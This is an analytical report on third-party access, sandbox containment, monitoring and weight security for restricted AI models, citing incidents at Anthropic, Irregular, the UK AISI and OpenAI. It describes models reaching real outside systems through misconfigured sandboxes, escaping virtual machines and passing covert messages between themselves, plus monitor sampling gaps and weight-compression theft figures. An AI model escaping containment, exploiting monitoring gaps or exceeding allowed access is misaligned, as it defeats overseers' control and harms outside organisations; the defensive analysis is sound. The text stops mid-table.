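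Contractors, vendors and outside evaluators often get access before the developer has a list of approved customers, and some get more access than most customers do. A red-teamer or an evaluator may need the model with its safeguards off, and an outside tester may also learn how the developer's defences work. According to ai.rud.is, a staff member of METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal use of AI. The tester found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has fixed some of them. Knowing about the others would help an intruder, and a tester keeps that knowledge even after the developer revokes their access.

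### Eleven months without blocking classifiers

According to Anthropic's August *Risk Report*, the company first deployed models with classifiers to block biological weapons content in May 2025, but its human feedback platforms lacked these classifiers until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the models through the platforms in that time and produced some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web. The vast majority of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

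When a classifier judges a conversation dangerous, the server normally blocks the answer and records the conversation for review. Traffic from the feedback platforms carried an "internal use" flag, which made Anthropic's software skip both steps. A contractor who asked for help with a pathogen would have got an answer unless the model itself refused, and reviewers would not have known about the request. They therefore could not tell an unprotected platform from one where nobody asked anything dangerous.

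The flag probably had a sensible purpose, since Anthropic's own teams used the same infrastructure and staff who study dangerous answers need to see them. The mistake was letting the exemption also cover 50,000 outsiders. If the flag had switched off only the blocking, Anthropic would probably have noticed the mistake within weeks, because some of the contractors were red-teamers whose job included sending harmful requests, and their conversations would have filled the review queue.

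A developer can guard against this by using separate switches for blocking and recording. It can also regularly count the people each exemption covers, which would make it easy to spot an internal-use exemption that covers 50,000 people.

### Vendors' screening and Anthropic's later review

Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026) still includes a stricter plan from October 2024, which the company described as non-binding. Under that plan, Anthropic would adjust safeguards for particular partners based on how trustworthy each partner was and how beneficial its work would be. This vetting would compensate for the reduced safeguards. On the feedback platforms, the safeguards were off, but Anthropic left the vetting of contractors to the vendors.

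Anthropic now says that many of these vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 is its category for known, rather than new, chemical and biological weapons. In a footnote, the company adds that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, for example as a red-teamer.

Because the server had recorded no flagged conversations, Anthropic had to search the transcripts it had kept. It used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to read every message that people had sent in the affected period and pick out harmful biological content. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and red-teaming exercises accounted for another 378. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though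 a handful of conversations could have had a harmless or a harmful purpose.

This is fairly good evidence about the 62. It is weaker evidence about the red-teaming transcripts, even though Anthropic suggests in a footnote that a malicious contractor could have worked as a red-teamer, whose harmful requests would look like assigned work. If ten of the 378 transcripts were real misuse, a random sample of 30 would miss all ten about 43 percent of the time. Anthropic could have reduced this doubt by reading the other 348, which is not many for a company of its size.

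Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because the conversations were mostly short. The reasoning, according to ai.rud.is, is that serious help with a biological weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks. But short conversations don't show that any one person got little help. The 133 million exchanges come to about 2,660 per contractor, or eight a day for eleven months, and a patient person could have spread a project over many conversations. thezvi also argues that a single interaction might be enough for someone stuck on one step. The lack of suspicious transcripts supports Anthropic's conclusion better than the shortness of the conversations does.

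The gap was still open when Anthropic published its first *Risk Report* in February 2026. The company admits that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface" in that report. It has since raised its February risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons from very low to low. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic's policy commits it to a new report every three to six months. A public rating can therefore stay wrong for six months even if the company keeps to its schedule.

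Anthropic says the discovery points to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It disclosed the gap partly so that other developers would check for the same mistake. The Next Web reported in August that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards, so it is hard to tell whether Anthropic was more careless than its rivals or more open about its mistakes.

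### Why a biological gap matters for cyber models

The missing classifiers screened for biological content, and it is unclear from the published accounts whether any cyber classifiers covered the same traffic. But developers also use classifiers on the same routes to protect cyber models, so a flag that exempts a route from biological classifiers could also exempt it from cyber classifiers.

Anthropic closed the gap before it released Fable 5 in June. If the gap had still been open and had also covered cyber classifiers, contractors rating Fable 5 would in effect have been using Mythos 5, which has the same weights. Unlike the contractors in April, they would not have needed a stolen API key.

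Anthropic's reassurance about short conversations is also less convincing for cyber models. A biological weapon still requires materials, a laboratory and a lot of time after the model has answered, whereas a contractor could copy an exploit from the answer and use it the same day. The hardest attacks, though, require a model that can run programs and keep trying for hours, and a rating website may offer only a chat window. A contractor limited to chat would probably have got help with flaws in code they pasted in, rather than a complete attack on a company's network.

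A developer can reduce this risk without vetting every rater as thoroughly as it vets a customer. Most rating work has nothing to do with exploits, so the developer can leave the cyber classifiers on for people who rate essays or spreadsheets and turn them off only for a small group of red-teamers it has vetted itself. If each check cost $200, an invented figure, checking 50,000 people would cost $10 million, while checking 300 would cost $60,000.

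### The open internet connection at Irregular

Anthropic gives cyber evaluators and some early partners models with reduced safeguards, so the evaluators' own systems have to prevent harm. Evaluators normally run the model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with practice targets, and repeat the exercises many thousands of times.

In 2026, Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, was running cyber evaluations of Claude models on systems that Anthropic believed were isolated, but an internet connection had been left open. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations. Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, pointed out in a letter to the company that the earliest incident dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months.

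The setup wrongly gave the models internet access, so they did not have to break out of anything to reach it. The evaluation's instructions also incorrectly stated that the model had no internet access, and in one exercise the invented target had the same name as a real website. Evaluators can check for such name clashes before running an exercise.

Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. It reviewed 141,006 runs. thezvi takes this as the number of runs with accidental internet access, but Casar describes it as the number reviewed and asks which period, models and types of evaluation the runs cover. Until that is clear, nobody can calculate a meaningful failure rate from the three incidents.

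Irregular's staff were probably best placed to find the open connection, because it was in their company's environment. Anthropic could also have found it by reading transcripts of the runs, which is how it eventually found the incidents. It monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards. If each of the three incidents took up one of the 141,006 runs, a random check of 1 percent of the runs would have had about a 3 percent chance of including at least one of them. To have a 95 percent chance, Anthropic would have had to check about 63 percent of the runs.

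Network logs would have been an easier way to raise the alarm. If a sandbox should contact only the model's endpoint, any other connection is a fault, and a simple program can detect it without judging what the model was doing.

Anthropic's account of its own responsibility is somewhat inconsistent. It says its internal security did not contribute to the incidents, because they happened in another company's environment. But in the same post, it calls the incidents a failure of operational security and admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. In the spring, it had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but it says this effort missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

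The admission is more convincing than the denial. A developer that supplies a model without safeguards decides how much to rely on the recipient's network settings, and it can insist on seeing them tested. Anthropic made the same kind of mistake as Irregular. When it reviewed its recent evaluations, it found misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of, though none of these cases compromised an outside system.

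The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident on 4 August that better isolation would not have prevented, because the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access with the model's cyber safeguards off. According to ai.rud.is, the institute ran one challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten of those runs a model acted against real targets. An evaluator that needs a live connection has to limit what the model may contact and be able to stop a run in progress.

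### Anthropic's changes in August and the questions from Congress

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models after the incidents. By 31 August it had resumed them and had asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices.

By default, the sandbox must have no internet access, and its only outside connection should be to the model's API. The API key stays outside the sandbox, where a small relay program can add it to each request, so that nothing inside can read or copy it. The evaluator should check this setup before every evaluation. It should also have the model look for ways out of the sandbox, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. The evaluator needs to confirm that each exercise is solvable, because a model is more likely to go outside the exercise when the intended target is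 offline.

The instructions must list the permitted targets and actions. Anthropic wants evaluators to word the limits as orders, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement of fact may turn out to be wrong. During each run, a monitor with the same list should alert a person and end the exercise if the model exceeds the limits.

A proper check before each evaluation would probably have found the open connection at Irregular. But the evaluator still carries out the check, and Anthropic did not explain in its post how it will confirm that evaluators keep their commitment. The practices also did not cover partners who use Mythos 5, which runs without cyber safeguards too. Anthropic said it was still developing similar practices for them.

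Anthropic has more control over its own evaluations. It built a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to leave it or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. A developer could use a similar classifier to protect itself from an evaluator's mistakes. A hosted model's commands leave the developer's server before the evaluator's software runs them, so the server could withhold any command aimed at an address outside the exercise. The developer would need an accurate list of targets from the evaluator, and a command that hid its destination might still get through.

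Casar's letter of 2 September was his second to Anthropic. His first, on 10 August, had asked about the incidents, and he considered the company's reply of 24 August insufficient. He now wanted to know whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unexpected outgoing traffic before 23 July, whether anyone had collected network logs, and whose job it was to review them. He also asked whether anyone had warned the company of the risk, whether it could now affirm that there were only three incidents, and when staff must tell the company's leadership, the affected organisations and the government. He asked for full responses by 15 September.

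The letter gives only Casar's side of the exchange, and a politician has reasons to present a company's answers as evasive. Still, answers to his questions about the logs would help establish who was responsible. If nobody collected logs, the two companies had no quick way to notice the open connection. If the logs existed but nobody had the job of reading them, Anthropic and Irregular had failed to divide the work properly, which would be easier to fix than a technical fault.

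### Terms to impose on third parties and check

The table shows, for each of seven conditions, what a developer can enforce with its own systems and what a vendor can only promise. A production key (third row) is one that works on the live service for ordinary customers.

| Condition | What the developer can enforce | What the vendor can only promise |
|---|---|---|
| Named users | The server refuses anyone who is not on the list | To screen each person properly |
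| Separate accounts | Each person needs their own login and hardware key | To stop staff from lending their accounts |
| No production keys | The vendor's keys work only on a separate endpoint, for assigned models | To store those keys safely |
| Central logging | The developer's servers record every request and answer | To log its own network traffic and hand over the records |
| Tested isolation | The developer withholds access until the sandbox passes a test | To leave the settings alone afterwards |
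| End date | The server refuses requests after that date | To delete the answers it has saved |
| Incident notice | Nothing, unless the developer detects the incident itself | To report problems promptly |

Registering users by name also helps the developer find out who is doing the work. A data-labelling vendor may pass a job to a subcontractor the developer has never heard of, but it can't easily do this unnoticed if every rater has to register and prove their identity to the developer. The developer still relies on the vendor for anything the vendor learned in an interview or from a former employer. The developer should make those enquiries itself for the small group that uses a restricted model without safeguards.

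The ban on production keys limits the damage if someone steals a vendor's key. Anthropic has seen intruders use a customer's stolen account or key to attack that same customer, and according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by comparing many requests over time. A thief who used an evaluator's key on the live service would be hard to distinguish from ordinary customers. On a separate endpoint with 12 known testers, a thirteenth user or a request at an odd hour is much easier to notice. The developer can also shut down that endpoint without interrupting service for other customers.

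Central logging can conflict with an evaluator's independence. An evaluator may not want the developer to study its exercises, because the developer could train the next model to pass them. In mid-August, Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of the AI Security Institute's July runs, according to ai.rud.is. As a compromise, the developer can keep the records sealed and open them only after an alarm, with the evaluator's knowledge. The evaluator then has to trust the developer to do this, unless a third organisation holds the key.

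The developer can partly automate the isolation test. Before each evaluation, a small program inside the sandbox tries to contact an address that the developer controls. If a message arrives, the connection is open and the server refuses to issue a token for that evaluation. The test is hard to skip through carelessness, but a dishonest evaluator could run the program in a different sandbox. The test also covers only the routes that the program tries. For full control, the developer could host the sandbox itself, though the evaluation would then be less independent.

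Access is best set to expire when the assignment ends. An evaluator on a three-week contract should have accounts that expire after three weeks, and an extension should require a new approval. The evaluator may still hold transcripts that contain working exploits, so the contract should say where it may store them and when it must delete them. The developer can ask for written confirmation, but this doesn't prove that the evaluator complied, so the developer should give an evaluator no more access than the test requires.

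Incident reporting depends most on the vendor, which can't report a problem its staff have missed or misunderstood. Even within one company, a warning may go no further than the team that sees it. Casar cites OpenAI's admission that an internal team saw unauthorised communication between its models in late May, but that nobody escalated its significance. A contract should therefore list the events a vendor must report, including any unexpected connection out of a sandbox and any use of a model by someone not assigned to it. It should also set a deadline in hours and name the person at the developer who receives the report. The developer can suspend the vendor's accounts the same day if its own logs show an event that the vendor failed to report in time.

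## Isolating the servers and protecting the weights

Suspending a vendor's accounts stops new requests, but it doesn't stop someone who has already copied the weights from using them. The developer therefore has to prevent copying by protecting the weight files and the machines that run the model. This takes several measures, because no single one stops every thief.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes a very demanding version of these measures, meant to let developers reach SL5, RAND's highest security level, by 2028 or 2029. A developer defending only against criminals can still use much of the draft, because most of its measures also hinder weaker attackers.

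### Separate networks and few copies

The developer can start by giving the restricted model its own network, cloud accounts and administrators. A password stolen from an engineer who doesn't work on the model then gives no access to the servers that hold the weights. This stops most opportunists and forces a criminal gang to break in a second time. It doesn't stop an insider who works on the model, or an intruder who finds a flaw in the connection between its network and the developer's main network.

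Isolated servers usually still share some service with other systems, such as a login system or a store of software packages. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July got out of their test environment partly by exploiting shared infrastructure. An intruder might use the same kind of service to get in. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI then removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced the permissions that staff hold permanently.

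Thiergart and colleagues describe a network with no connection to the outside world. Within it, isolated areas called Weight Enclaves contain the weights and the machines that need them for training or answering requests. Only software that the developer has tested and signed may run in an enclave, and nobody may try out code there interactively. Researchers run their experiments elsewhere on the network and send requests to the model. An intruder who controlled a researcher's computer could therefore send requests to the model but not read its weights. The arrangement would fail if the intruder got malicious code through the testing and signing.

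Every copy of the weights needs this protection, so the developer should keep as few as it can. As an invented example, suppose a model has six copies, four at data centres, one in a backup and one on a test cluster, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of being stolen in a year. The chance of at least one theft is then about 11 percent, compared with 4 percent for two copies. With only one copy, customers would lose access to the model whenever its site failed. Keeping few copies does not protect against an attacker who can already reach one of them.

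### Encryption in storage and in use

Encryption makes the weight files useless to anyone who lacks the key, such as a thief who steals a disk or a storage administrator who copies a backup. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* lists encryption of unreleased weights, both in storage and in transit between machines, among OpenAI's recommended security controls.

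Current systems can't run a large model on encrypted weights at a useful speed, so the server decrypts them first. An intruder who controls the server can then read the weights from its memory. Confidential computing addresses this by keeping the decrypted weights in a protected part of the hardware that the server's operating system and administrators cannot read.

The protection depends on releasing the decryption key only to approved software. When the chip that does the model's calculations (the accelerator) starts up, it computes a short fingerprint of the software it is loading and signs it with a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip. A separate key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software. If the signature is valid and the fingerprint is on the list, the server sends the key in a form that only that chip can read. If somebody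 has altered the software, its fingerprint won't match the list and the weights stay encrypted.

In principle, this stops a dishonest administrator at a cloud company and an intruder who has taken over the operating system. It doesn't stop an attacker who can add an entry to the approved list, or one who exploits a flaw in the approved software, because that software still has the right fingerprint.

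Present chips also fall short of what Thiergart and colleagues want. They want the accelerator to control the isolation, but on Nvidia's Blackwell chips it depends on a protected area in the computer's main processor. Manufacturers also exclude physical attacks from their security claims for such products. Thiergart and colleagues worry, too, that an attacker could leak data by combining several individually approved operations. They suggest having the chip check the order of operations, or allowing only fixed bundles that have been checked for leaks. Chip makers need years to add security features to their designs, so a developer has to request them long in advance.

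For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and civil society to rank areas of work on AI security. Confidential computing ranked fourth for importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Some of the paper's authors work for companies that sell AI security services, but the interests they disclose are in testing, auditing and monitoring, so they had less obvious reason to favour hardware.

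### Administrators and the building

Encryption makes the people who control the keys more important. Thiergart and colleagues require two authorised people for sensitive operations on the weights, at least one of them from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. The developer can enforce this by splitting a key so that neither person's part works alone. This prevents a single bribed employee, or an outsider with one employee's stolen credentials, from releasing the weights, but it doesn't stop two keyholders who conspire or an intruder who controls both keyholders' computers.

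The second danger is a reason to control the machines that administrators use. If an administrator reads email on the computer that manages the weight servers, one malicious attachment could give an outsider control of that computer. The developer can issue each administrator a separate computer that has no email or web browser, runs only approved programs and connects only to the restricted servers. Those servers should refuse connections from any other machine. These measures defeat most attacks that rely on fake messages or stolen passwords, but they don't stop a dishonest administrator, who already has an approved computer.

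To reduce that risk, Thiergart and colleagues sort every job into five levels of sensitivity. All staff fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances, and the employer repeats its checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. A company can use only sources legally open to private employers, so Thiergart and colleagues doubt that, without government help, its vetting would be enough against a state. They are also unsure how closely a company may monitor its staff in US states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois.

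Someone who gets into the building may be able to bypass the network defences. The draft bases its building rules on those for rooms where the US government handles secret intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier, and interlocking doors stop anyone from following another person in. The rules require two cleared people to be present at all times and ban wireless devices. Shielded enclosures weaken the radio signals from the machines that hold the weights by 100 decibels, to a ten-billionth of their power, which makes the signals much harder for a state's specialists to intercept.

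These precautions stop burglars and visitors who plant devices, but not someone who hacks in from another country or a factory worker who alters a chip before delivery. To catch altered chips, Thiergart and colleagues recommend physical inspection, including by X-ray, and tests on a sample of chips before the developer accepts them. A developer that rents its servers also needs the cloud company to follow the rules on building security, but may have little power to insist.

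### How long it takes to remove the weights

Even an intruder who can read the weights still has to get them out. An egress limit is a cap on how much data can leave a system in a given time. Because the weights of a large model take up far more space than its answers, the cap can leave room for the answers and still make theft slow. The time needed is

time = size ÷ (rate × compression),

where compression is how many times smaller the thief can make the files. A model with one trillion parameters, the individual numbers in its weights, occupies 2 terabytes at two bytes each. At 1 megabyte a second, removing it takes 2 million seconds, or about 23 days. After tenfold compression, it takes 2.3 days.

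| Cap on outgoing data | No compression | Tenfold | Hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megabytes a second | 2.3 days | 5.6 hours | 33 minutes |
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | 2.3 days | 5.6 hours |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 231 days | 23 days | 2.3 days |
| 10 kilobytes a second | 6.3 years | 231 days | 23 days |

The right cap on outgoing data depends on how quickly the developer would notice an intruder. If the developer expects detection to take 30 days, a cap of 100 kilobytes a second is low enough only if the thief cannot compress the files. Thiergart and colleagues don't give a figure, because the right one depends on the attacker and the size of the model. They want hardware to enforce the cap. An intruder who had taken over a server could change a limit set in its software, but could not easily change a separate device remotely.

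How low the cap can go depends on how much output customers need. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a typical user of a text service receives ten pages a day, or about 30 kilobytes. At that rate, 5,000 approved users need less than 2 kilobytes a second on average. But AI agents doing security work write much more. If each user's agent produced a million tokens a day, at roughly four bytes each, the same 5,000 users would need about 230 kilobytes a second, and more at busy times. An intruder who could use all of that capacity would need 100 days to copy out the uncompressed model, or ten days after tenfold compression.

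The cap is much harder to set if the restricted model shares its weights with a public one. If a hundred million people each receive ten pages a day, the daily total is 3 terabytes, which is larger than the whole model. The developer could divide the public service among many groups of servers, each with its own small cap, so that an intruder in one group could use only that group's cap. But each group needs a copy of the weights, and every extra copy gives thieves another target.

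An egress limit also works less well for small models. A model with 20 billion parameters occupies 40 gigabytes, which an attacker could extract in about 11 hours at 1 megabyte a second. Distillation requires even less data. If each transcript takes up 50 kilobytes, an attacker could extract the 10,000 that Anthropic considers enough for a successful attack in about eight minutes at the same rate. Network limits also can't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a portable drive.

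### How far a thief could compress a model

Developers compress models to run them more cheaply, but the compressed version has to work quickly and well. A thief can compress a model further, accepting more damage and repairing it later with additional training. Brown and colleagues tested how much smaller this makes the files. They compressed two models from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2 family, trained the damaged copies briefly, and measured their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing earns about 25 percent. The reductions in the table are relative to an original size of 16 bits per parameter.

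| Model | Bits per parameter | Reduction in size | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | None | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 8 times | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 14 times | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 28 times | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | None | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 5 times | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 7 times | 61.2% |
| | 1.52 | 11 times | 48.5% |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points when Brown and colleagues made it 14 times smaller, which they round up to 16 times. The larger model lost 22 points when made 11 times smaller. It received only 50 million tokens of repair training, compared with a billion for the smaller model, which may explain much of the difference. At 3 bits per parameter, a standard compression method worked as well as the new one on the larger model, so the new method mainly matters when a thief needs very small files.

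The paper's claim that hundredfold compression is possible has weaker support. For Llama-3-70B, a larger model from Meta, Brown and colleagues measured only how far the compressed weights differed from the originals. The difference stayed small at 0.1 bits per parameter, a 160-fold reduction, but they did not test whether the compressed model could still answer questions. They did not test exploit writing on any model, and that skill could deteriorate sooner than multiple-choice performance. A developer setting a cap should still assume at least tenfold compression, because many thieves would accept a somewhat less capable copy.

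Brown and colleagues also estimate how compression would affect a theft in which an intruder hides the weights of a 1.8-trillion-parameter model in a public service's ordinary answers. They assume that the developer has a 0.1 percent chance of noticing the theft each day. By their formula, with their highest estimates of the intruder's share of the traffic, extracting the weights through a text-only service takes about 6,000 days, and the intruder has less than a 1 percent chance of finishing unnoticed. With 32-fold compression, which they call extreme, the extraction takes 188 days and the chance rises to 83 percent.

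By the same formula, raising the developer's daily chance of noticing the intruder to 1 percent would cut the intruder's chance of success from 83 to about 15 percent. The formula treats the daily chance as fixed, although an intruder who sends more data is probably easier to notice. It also shows that it is easier to steal from services that send images or speech, because they send much more data. A cyber model rarely needs to produce either, so its developer could turn both off and set a lower cap.

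The paper tests three defences that alter the weights. One uses extra training to make a model 3 to 10 percent harder to compress, which would lengthen a 2.3-day theft by less than six hours. Another repeatedly rearranges the weights, without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. Brown and colleagues found that a thief could undo some of the rearrangement, although recovering a whole model was much harder.

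They prefer the third, a forensic watermark hidden in the weights that records where and when a particular copy was running. Adding it took a tenth of a second, and it survived a short period of further training. They did not test whether a thief could remove it on purpose. A developer could use the mark to identify which site had leaked, but only after obtaining the stolen files, and a gang that ran the model privately would have no reason to release them. The egress limit is more useful for preventing theft, and Brown and colleagues call it one of the most straightforward and effective defences.

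### What the SL5 standard would cost a developer

The draft covers only measures that need years of preparation, such as new buildings and chips. Thiergart and colleagues want a developer to be able to complete the rest within six months of deciding it needs this level of security. They thank OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security for their contributions, but note that this doesn't imply endorsement.

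Research would slow down, partly because everything from outside, including web pages and training data, would wait in a separate area until software had screened it for hidden attacks. A person would review anything suspicious. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available screening cannot reliably catch a sophisticated attacker, so protection would be incomplete despite the delay.

Training one model across several sites might become impossible. Each Weight Enclave must fit within one facility and may not connect directly to another, so transfers above the cap would travel on encrypted drives. Training normally requires machines to exchange updates constantly. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some training could work with one exchange a day, and they list this as an unsolved problem.

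The draft also leaves open who should certify the buildings. It allows a company's own security chief to do it, but leaves unresolved whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance. A security chief who reports to the chief executive may find it hard to close a building that researchers need, so an outside inspector would make the rule stronger.

### The scientists' letter and OpenAI's changes

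In an open letter published on 13 October 2026, scientists including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio asked organisations that develop, deploy or test AI models with cyber abilities to adopt strong containment immediately and "initially default to air gapping". Air gapping means leaving a system with no connection to outside networks. Reuters' *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reported about 400 signatories, and dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* reported 463, from 34 countries.

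The letter's signatories don't want every model to stay disconnected permanently. They propose an international body that would set standards for connecting models safely, record containment failures and eventually make them public. According to InfoCom, they also ask developers to consider how poorly they can predict each connected model's behaviour when deciding what it may do. InfoCom later counted 499 signatures.

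The letter responds to incidents like those at Hugging Face and Irregular. Disconnection would also hinder thieves, who would have to get into the building or recruit someone inside. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. Reuters reports that he considers the recent incidents mainly engineering failures rather than signs of an existential risk. He may be right, but engineering failures are also a reason to disconnect the systems, because doing so removes connections that engineers could misconfigure.

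OpenAI adopted part of this approach ten days later. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI will train its most advanced models without live internet access. It built an "offline world" of stored web pages so that the models can still learn to search and browse. Anthropic had begun limiting its newest models' access to the open internet two weeks earlier, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026).

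Before OpenAI's decision, Steven Adler, a former researcher at the company, warned that cutting data centres off completely would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in places such as Iowa. He doubted that the added security would justify the burden for a company that did this alone. Thiergart and colleagues would let researchers work from distant offices over encrypted lines, but those offices would need the same shielded construction as the data centre. They are also unsure whether anyone can secure a long-distance line against a leading state.

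OpenAI's changes were less drastic, but Help Net Security reported in August that tighter security had still caused "significant costs and delays" to the company's research, and that many training and evaluation jobs remained paused until engineers had upgraded their environments. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. An OpenAI security engineer cited by InfoCom said that training uses many different tools and that thousands of researchers build and change the environments. Any of these changes could open a connection by mistake.

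The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access* reported that a model in training got online in September from an environment OpenAI had meant to keep offline. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until 1 October. It later had teams of its own models look for ways out of its isolated systems. Engadget reports that the models escaped from virtual machines, simulated computers meant to keep a program away from the real one. They also found a way to pass messages to each other through a processor's temporary memory. OpenAI fixed several of the flaws and added checks for unauthorised communication.

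OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, concludes from the Hugging Face incident that "we should not rely on sandboxing alone" to contain highly capable models. The company now uses three layers of isolation. A sandbox limits what the model can do, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and barriers around the network and cloud accounts cut the cluster off from the internet. OpenAI also monitors its most advanced models in most internal and external uses. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) notes that the company did not claim its isolation was impossible to breach.

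According to Diario TI, OpenAI acknowledged in October that even this cluster needs some outside connections for running and monitoring experiments. The barriers therefore presumably block the models' traffic while letting engineers in. An intruder with an engineer's access might get through them, so OpenAI still needs the controls on administrators and keys. Its post mainly covers containing the models, with much less about protecting their weights from theft.

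### Why a model that partners use has to stay connected

A developer can disconnect a model while training or testing it. Once partners use the model, it needs a connection to receive their requests and return its answers. The draft SL5 standard avoids this problem because the network it describes serves only the developer's own staff. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it mainly for a company whose models do internal research, which the writers expect to provide much of the models' value.

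A developer with partners could try to keep the model disconnected in other ways, but none is practical. Partners' staff could work in secure offices on the developer's network, but a programme with 200 partners might then need 200 shielded rooms. Couriers could carry requests and answers on drives. That might suit a yearly review of important code, but it would be too slow for an AI agent, which needs each answer before it can take its next step. The developer could also give each partner a sealed machine containing the model, but this would put 200 copies of the weights in other organisations' buildings, and the experts list the tamper-proof module that might protect them as something still to be built.

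A more realistic design puts the model in a Weight Enclave and connects it to the outside through a single gateway. The gateway is a separate machine that checks each user's credentials and permissions, passes text requests in and text answers out, and enforces the egress limit. The model's servers cannot open connections of their own, so an intruder who takes one over can't simply send the weights to another address. Any program a task requires runs on the partner's computer.

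The developer can also reduce what leaves the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, which allows a lower cap. Removing the reasoning probably also makes distillation harder, because it is useful training material. But partners would lose access to that reasoning, which an analyst may want to check before taking a hospital system offline.

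The cap may also inconvenience partners. If a serious flaw became public and every partner asked for help on the same afternoon, answers would queue at the gateway. The developer could set a higher limit for emergencies and require two people to switch it on, for a few hours at most. At ten times the usual rate, six hours would give a thief as much capacity as two and a half ordinary days.

The gateway doesn't stop an intruder who has a partner's credentials. A carefully written request might exploit a flaw in the gateway's software, so the developer should keep that software small enough to examine thoroughly. A thief could also send the weights out slowly enough to stay under the cap, unless somebody noticed.

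The copy that partners use needs as much protection as the one in the research cluster. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI employees can use a model with access to the internet and company systems once it has passed a review, so isolation is strictest during research. This makes sense if the main worry is how an untested model behaves, but a thief gains as much from the weights after the review as before it. If the developer trains a model on an isolated cluster and then copies it to ordinary cloud servers for its partners, a thief can attack those servers instead.

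## Detecting unauthorised use and cutting it off

If an intruder has a partner's credentials, the developer can detect them only by noticing requests that the partner would be unlikely to make. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outsider that contractors were misusing its models.

### What to record and how much of it to read

A thief might copy the credential of the hospital analyst who asked a restricted model about her appointment software. To tell the thief's requests from hers, the server should record the time of each request, the person and program that sent it, the credential, the device and the network address. It should also record the model requested, the model that answered, the safeguard setting applied and the result of each check, along with the text of the request and answer and any classifier warning. The server must write these records itself instead of copying names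 from the request.

The developer needs to log refused requests as carefully as answered ones. Someone trying to guess a model's name will probably get several "not found" replies before guessing correctly, and those failed attempts are the earliest warning the developer could get.

The records should go to a separate system as they are made, where the people who run the model cannot change or delete them. If a cloud company sends its logs only once a week, an intruder on that platform has up to seven days before the developer can notice anything. A program should also raise an alarm when a busy route stops producing warnings. The flag that disabled logging on Anthropic's human feedback platforms meant that no warnings came for eleven months, which was suspicious in itself on a route that carried millions of conversations.

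A person or program then has to read the records. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's programs for monitoring internal traffic checked 25 percent of the consequential actions that common coding agents took, 0.2 percent of other traffic in which a model used tools, and about 0.02 percent of most of the rest. A filter then passed about 50 cases a week to human researchers. The cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating all occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2 percent.

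At that rate, the program has an 18 percent chance of reading at least one of 100 harmful requests from the same person. For 1,000 requests the chance is 86 percent, and the program may still classify what it reads as harmless. Sampling makes sense for a company's entire internal traffic, but a restricted model has few enough users that a program can read everything. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI already monitors all activity by its most advanced research models.

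### Signs that the wrong person is using a credential

Each sign in the table has an innocent explanation, so the first response should be one that an honest user can put up with.

| Sign | What the log shows | Innocent explanation | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
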